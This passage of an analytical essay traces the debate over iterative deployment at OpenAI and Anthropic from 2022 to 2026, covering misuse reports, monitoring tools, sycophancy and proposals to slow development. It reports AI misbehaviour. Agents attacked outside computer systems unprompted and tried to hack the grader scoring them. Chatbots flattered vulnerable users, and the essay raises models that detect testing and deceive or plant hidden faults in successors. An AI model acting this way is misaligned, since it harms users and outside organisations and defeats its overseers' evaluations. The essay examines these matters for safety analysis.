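OpenAI had monitored GPT-3's customers for misuse from the start, but it was slower to publish what it found about ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) came out in February, nearly 15 months after ChatGPT and more than three and a half years after the API. It concluded that the models gave state-backed hackers only limited help. In May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the propagandists the company had caught had not gained significantly larger audiences by using its services. OpenAI continued the reports with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Only a company that can see its users' accounts could have written them. But because they cover malicious use, they don't address problems among users who break no rules, such as a lonely person whom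 a chatbot flatters.

By contrast, in early 2023 OpenAI started measuring how often people came back to ChatGPT. A business needs that figure, but it was also one of the numbers that made the April 2025 update look like a success.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described Clio, Anthropic's main tool for studying use at scale, 21 months after the company first offered Claude to businesses. Clio uses Claude to summarise each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries, names each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse. For ordinary research, it discards groups that come from too few accounts. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio sorted 94% correctly.

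Anthropic drops some of these privacy protections for safety work, so that a few authorised staff can trace a pattern to particular accounts. Clio exposed a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, though no single conversation had broken the rules. When Anthropic released a Claude model that could operate a computer in October 2024, it used Clio to look for problems it hadn't predicted. Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's filters, which had flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked for a translation.

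Tamkin and colleagues argued that testing before release can cover only "issues we think to look for", which is close to OpenAI's argument of 2022 and 2023. But Tamkin and colleagues used this argument to justify monitoring a model that people were already using, and did not claim that a lab should release a model in order to monitor it. They also admitted that Clio can't reliably find rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, or observe what people do after a conversation ends.

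In a later project, Anthropic connected use more directly to training. It examined how people asked Claude for personal guidance, using a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. After Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on examples of relationship guidance, the model was sycophantic in such conversations half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic measured the improvement itself, so outsiders have to trust its definition of sycophancy.

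### Who pays for the lessons

Critics of learning from release object that the lab learns while its users are harmed. By 2025 the harm was much greater than in 2023, when people complained about being guinea pigs. Krueger, who had since left OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The 2024 experiment with simulated users showed the same problem on a small scale, because the 2% who were easiest to manipulate got the worst treatment while the average rating went up.

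OpenAI explained in May 2025 that it can't predict every issue, and that for subtle changes in tone or style "real-world use helps us spot problems". Anthropic's researchers likewise wrote that tests before release can't anticipate every use. Both are right about surprises such as the goblins, and OpenAI could not have learned from red teaming that 0.15% of its users showed signs of suicidal intent in a given week. The argument is much weaker for dangers that a company's own staff have already reported. The company could test for those before release, and recruit volunteers who know what they are testing.

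Learning about a harm also doesn't determine what a company will do about it. OpenAI accepted some commercial cost when it made GPT-5 less flattering in August 2025, as some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. But in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees who spoke to the *Times*. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

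## 2025 and 2026: the doctrine restated, disputed and limited

In March 2025, about seven weeks before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, its fullest defence of iterative deployment. OpenAI based the practice on a theory of how AGI would arrive. It said it had once pictured a discontinuous path, on which AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single moment. It now expected a continuous path, on which the first AGI would be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

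If AGI arrives in one jump, a lab can learn little about its safety directly from today's models, because they are too unlike it. The lab can only rehearse by handling weak models as though they were dangerous. If progress is continuous, each system resembles the next, so a lab can learn how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one. OpenAI concluded that on the continuous view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It cited its initial decision to hold back GPT-2 as an example of how it had acted under the older, single-jump view.

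OpenAI also used the contrast to explain the arguments over ChatGPT. It called the launch a Rorschach test, because people who expected a jump saw it as a setback for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought this explanation missed ChatGPT's main effects, which were to set off a rush of spending on language models, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. None of that depends on whether progress is gradual. He seems right, since even when progress is gradual, a race leaves less time to learn from each system before the next one arrives.

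Elsewhere in the document OpenAI was more careful, writing that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It wanted to study dangerous behaviour in secure environments before it appeared in real use. If a model became too risky to release, OpenAI might withhold it and release only tools or technologies the model had developed. The company would then have to learn about the model from its own staff and testers, not from outside users.

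### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, who had helped decide how to release GPT-2, objected to OpenAI's use of it as an example. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported his view that the release had been "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of this rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

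He also worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to act on a future concern, and would otherwise "just keep shipping".

The 2019 posts mostly support him. Neither of OpenAI's main reasons for holding GPT-2 back, the risk of misuse and the need to practise publication norms, depends on AGI arriving suddenly. And staged release was already a way to learn from the current system.

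Still, "100% consistent" is too strong, because OpenAI had already trained every version of GPT-2 and couldn't use lessons from the staged release to build a safer one. OpenAI's 2025 account also has some basis, since Jack Clark had defended the staged release as a precedent for later high-stakes research, which is quite close to practising for the AGI moment. But practising makes sense whether AGI comes suddenly or slowly. In 2025, OpenAI mistakenly attached a theory about AGI to a decision it had explained in other terms.

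OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment, but it seems to have revised the passage. In the copy that Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2, while the current text says, accurately, that it "initially didn't release" it. The phrase "outsized caution" was already there by 7 March, when Nolan quoted it, so OpenAI probably made that edit within days of publishing. OpenAI may have been answering Brundage, but if so it conceded very little, since the passage still uses GPT-2 to illustrate the discontinuous view.

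### If the next model is different

The case for learning from each model depends on the theory of continuous progress, so that theory matters more than the history. Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for the models of 2025, with proper precautions, but doubted that it would keep working. He argued that safety methods that suit one model may fail on the next, and that this is quite likely to happen just as failures become more dangerous, because a single new ability can cause both. If a model learns to recognise when somebody is testing it, for example, its test results become less reliable at the same time as it becomes better at deceiving people.

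He thought several of OpenAI's own systems had already been sudden steps, among them GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. These examples only partly support his case, because OpenAI got through all of them without a catastrophe, which suggests that a jump in ability doesn't always make the old lessons useless. He answered that past success is poor reassurance when the technology is improving exponentially, and that a lab will respond too late if it waits until it can see the harm.

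Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, made a more practical objection. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between them, and he wasn't convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be so similar. By that standard, the argument fits a small update to an existing chatbot much better than a model trained in a new way or one that acts for days without supervision, though the GPT-4o update showed that even a small change can go wrong.

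Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, said that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the document an excuse to release things without testing them properly in isolation. That is unfair, because OpenAI promised in the document to test both before and after release. Chaudhry's point is harder to answer, because a lab that releases a model to find out what it missed accepts that the model may have unfixed faults.

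Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment could work very well, but only for a lab that used it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI's doctrine fell short of this standard because the company had rarely said in advance which findings would make it stop. He believed OpenAI had done it properly with GPT-2, by testing its fears while it could still turn the model off. That isn't quite right, because OpenAI could have cancelled the next stage of the release but could not recall a version that people had already downloaded. Mowshowitz himself distinguished between open and closed iterative deployment. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can respond to trouble, so it can safely release more aggressively than one that gives the model away.

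### Fewer fixed rules, more checks before release

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its 2023 scaling policy had promised to stop training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. That was the most definite rule at either lab to ensure safety work kept up with the next model. According to The Next Web, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, criticised the change in November, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

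OpenAI kept promoting its doctrine. According to dig.watch's summary, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, Altman stressed iterative deployment, alongside democratic safeguards and global governance, in a keynote at an AI summit in India. Later, in *Our principles*, he credited the worry over GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to the strategy. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, named after his promise about how the company would operate, observes that he now talked about broad deployment where he used to talk about AGI. Eleven months earlier he had written that "the takeoff has started".

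A promise to correct course is reasonable for mistakes that a company can undo, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. But a company can't undo what people have already done with a model, or restore the time that rivals cut from safety work as they hurried to catch up.

During the summer OpenAI also began to talk about government checks before release. In July, Fortune's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S. officials* (2026) covered one set of talks. In early September, Altman confirmed that the US administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. The review was voluntary, "but we of course did it", he said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He expected such reviews to become more important as models improved. Both labs also limited the release of some models in 2026, including Anthropic's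 Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These steps are compatible with iterative deployment, but they mean that part of the learning happens before the public gets the model.

Altman nevertheless defended general release in an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 24 August. According to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访：AI还没有到iPhone时刻，不缺技术缺交互* (2026), he said that OpenAI gives each generation of models to vast numbers of users as soon as it can, and watches for alignment failures and security holes. He didn't think a company could solve these problems by cutting itself off from reality. He also said that the predicted end of the world had not happened, and that people should update their forecasts.

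Years without disaster are some evidence against predictions that weak models would cause disaster, but they are much weaker evidence about strong models, as Anthropic had warned in 2023.

In the same interview, Altman said he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software business in 2023. He attributed the fact that it hadn't to the economy's enormous inertia, which he thought was good because it makes the transition smoother. But this inertia also complicates OpenAI's claim that releases give society time to adapt. If people and companies change their habits more slowly than the models improve, each new release comes before they have adjusted to the last, and a faster schedule widens the gap.

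### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 2 September Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that they would be sobering for everybody. Ten days later he and Anthropic's chief executive were calling for the industry to slow down, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported.

Amodei (2026) made the call in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman backed it the same day. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, earlier in 2026 OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside organisations' computer systems, although nothing in their task called for it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet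 and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

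The essay is relevant to the learning rationale mostly because of what Amodei said about an earlier proposal to pause. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could therefore reduce the danger a great deal.

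This is hard to reconcile with some of what he and his colleagues said before. On the 2022 podcast he had argued for using existing models to study later problems early, and Anthropic's first papers were based on the same idea. He could reply that studying weak models was worth doing but not worth slowing down for, which is consistent if the early research was only modestly useful. But if researchers learned little about the dangers of capable agents by studying the chatbots of 2023, they can't have learned much about those dangers from several years of releasing them to the public either, though they may have learned more about flattery and spam.

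OpenAI's doctrine treats release as the source of lessons, but Amodei argued in his essay that labs need more time to learn, which they can get by training the next model later. He wanted companies to take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not mean that companies should stop training models or making technical progress.

### How much harm to accept

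Altman supported slowing down but continued to defend wide access. He told Politico in October that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026). He would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He did not extend this to the worst outcomes, such as a serious loss of control to AI. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the same exception as "catastrophic risks".

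Altman said some people think AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains. He called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models.

A doctrine of learning from mistakes needs a limit of this kind, because nobody can learn from a mistake that leaves no chance to try again. But the limit is hard to apply. OpenAI has argued since 2022 that a lab can't foresee everything a model will do, and that release reveals the rest. To rule out catastrophe, however, a lab has to know before release that none of the surprises will be catastrophic. The less a developer knows about a model, the stronger the arguments become both for and against releasing it.

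Altman could answer that some harms are easier to limit than others. A chatbot without access to tools can give terrible advice, but it can't break into a computer system by itself. This difference would justify releasing models whose abilities are well understood and being much more careful with agents, whose actions have direct effects.

The incidents with OpenAI's agents put the doctrine under strain. In October Altman said that OpenAI would disclose more cases of its models acting without permission, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). On 18 November he defended iterative deployment at the *New York Times*'s DealBook Summit. According to a Chinese report based on the newspaper's coverage, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026), he described the incidents as lessons in a learning process.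 He said that contact with reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe.

This claim goes further than any OpenAI had previously made about release. In 2022 it wrote that it had learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone. In November 2026 Altman said the only known way to learn was from reality, while also bringing more research into the process. Two days earlier OpenAI had announced that independent researchers from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, would evaluate its models.

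The incidents are also a poor example of what public release teaches. By Amodei's account, the agents had tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance, which suggests that they were being tested, not working for a customer. OpenAI learned something from contact with the real world, as did the organisations whose systems the agents attacked. But if the agents got out of a test, the case shows that a lab can have that contact without releasing anything, and its lesson is more about containing tests than about releasing models.

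Altman sounded more cautious in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026), an English report on the same session. Asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called racing "in the fog of war" a bad thing and said more caution was needed now. If the two labs know so little about each other's work, each is learning mostly from its own mistakes, and the public is exposed to some of the same mistakes from both.

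### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce several delays, but he again rejected a pause in all AI work as "infeasible and undesirable".

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | From November to January, at least six weeks | To protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment |
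| General release of some advanced models | Postponed | They had not met the standards Anthropic wanted for more capable models |
| Internal use of one model | During further testing | Testing was not finished |
| Use of new frontier models in research on building stronger ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To examine each model before it helps to build the next |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The table's details come from *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Smaller research projects continued, and customers kept the models they had. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model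 pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible worry about one had prompted the delay to pretraining. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that the aim was to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety". He said he would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by ...", a condition also reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic therefore judges its own progress, although the embedded evaluators may be able to tell outsiders whether it made that judgement seriously.

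Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported a model-based estimate from his AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thought this was slightly too low. The estimate is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

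Both could be right, since they are measuring different things. A product released six weeks late can lose customers to a competitor even if the technology as a whole hardly slows down. But if Lifland is even roughly right, the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to lose business for the sake of safety than of how much the delay improved safety.

He rated the 14-day wait more highly because it applies to every new model, while a delay to one training run happens only once. Over five successive models the waits would add up to ten weeks, though researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait,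 perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimated that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Lifland still considered it far too little. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the belief behind Amodei's plan, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He complained that Amodei asserted this without really arguing for it.

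Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But in 2023 Anthropic had explained why it would be hard to find out in time whether AI could be built safely.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there was also reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they wanted AI labs to agree on such limits. The limits would change over time, and at each new threshold of capability, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going further.

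The new proposal is a considerable shift from March 2025, when Brundage worried that OpenAI wanted its critics to prove a danger before it would hold anything back. Now the developer would have to prove that its safeguards are good enough. The proposal resembles the scaling policy Anthropic adopted in 2023, and because it applies to building more capable systems, a lab could not avoid it by not releasing a model.

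Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, but he drew attention to an important detail, which is that OpenAI referred to a measure called perplexity as a standard for tracking progress. In its usual form, perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text:

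perplexity = e^L, where L is the average of −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better.

Perplexity is convenient for setting limits because developers can forecast it before training. But particular abilities can appear suddenly, as Ganguli and colleagues had shown with GPT-3's arithmetic. A limit based on perplexity could therefore let through a model that had suddenly become much better at something dangerous, which is the same objection Mowshowitz made to the continuous view. Any such limit would also need direct tests of dangerous abilities.

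### Learning from models that stay inside

Six days before the two statements, Axios had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe.

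If labs keep their best models to themselves, they will have to learn about them from their own staff and outside evaluators. This has a precedent at OpenAI, where the API reportedly began as a way to let more colleagues try the models. Labs can learn a good deal from internal use about how a model behaves during long, difficult work, especially now that AI helps build its successors. They can't learn from it how criminals would use the model or how many lonely people would come to depend on it.

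Using a model only inside the company is not obviously the cautious choice either. A model that introduces hidden faults into its successor could do far more damage than a chatbot that misleads a customer, and nobody outside the company would be able to notice. Amodei's proposals for legislation therefore cover internal use. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and governments could block either.

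OpenAI still makes most of the original argument. Altman said in August that releasing models to users exposes alignment failures and security holes, and in November that there was no other known way to make AI safe. But OpenAI now accepts outside tests before release and wants safeguards to come before further progress.

Anthropic has never emphasized learning from public use as much as OpenAI has. In 2026 Amodei valued current models for what researchers could learn by studying them, and he gave a different reason for competing in the market, which he calls the Race to the Top. He argues that a company that succeeds with responsible practices attracts staff and customers, and competitors then copy the practices. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. His argument for selling models rests on influencing other labs, so it would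 hold even if Anthropic learned nothing from its customers.

So far internal learning has supplemented public learning more than it has replaced it. Anthropic announced two new Claude models on 9 November, three weeks before it revealed that it had postponed others. But keeping some models internal weakens the claim that release prepares society for what is coming. People can't get used to a system they have never seen, and if the public models fall further behind the internal ones, the public will be experiencing technology that the labs have already surpassed.

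It also relies much more on what a lab can find out by itself in a short time. Anthropic's experiment would give its researchers 14 days. OpenAI's staff took months to discover why GPT-5.1 kept mentioning goblins, even with public complaints to help them, and GPT-5.5 was already in training by then.
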